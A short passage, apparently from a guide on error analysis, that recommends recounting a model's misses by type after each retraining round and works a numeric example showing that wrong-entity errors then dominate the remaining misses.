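Each round of retraining should also begin with a new count of misses by type. If retraining halves the 30 number misses in the earlier example and changes nothing else, 85 misses remain, and the 50 wrong entities make up 59% of them. More training examples of wrong numbers could then prevent at most 15 more misses, while catching a third of the wrong entities would prevent about 17.
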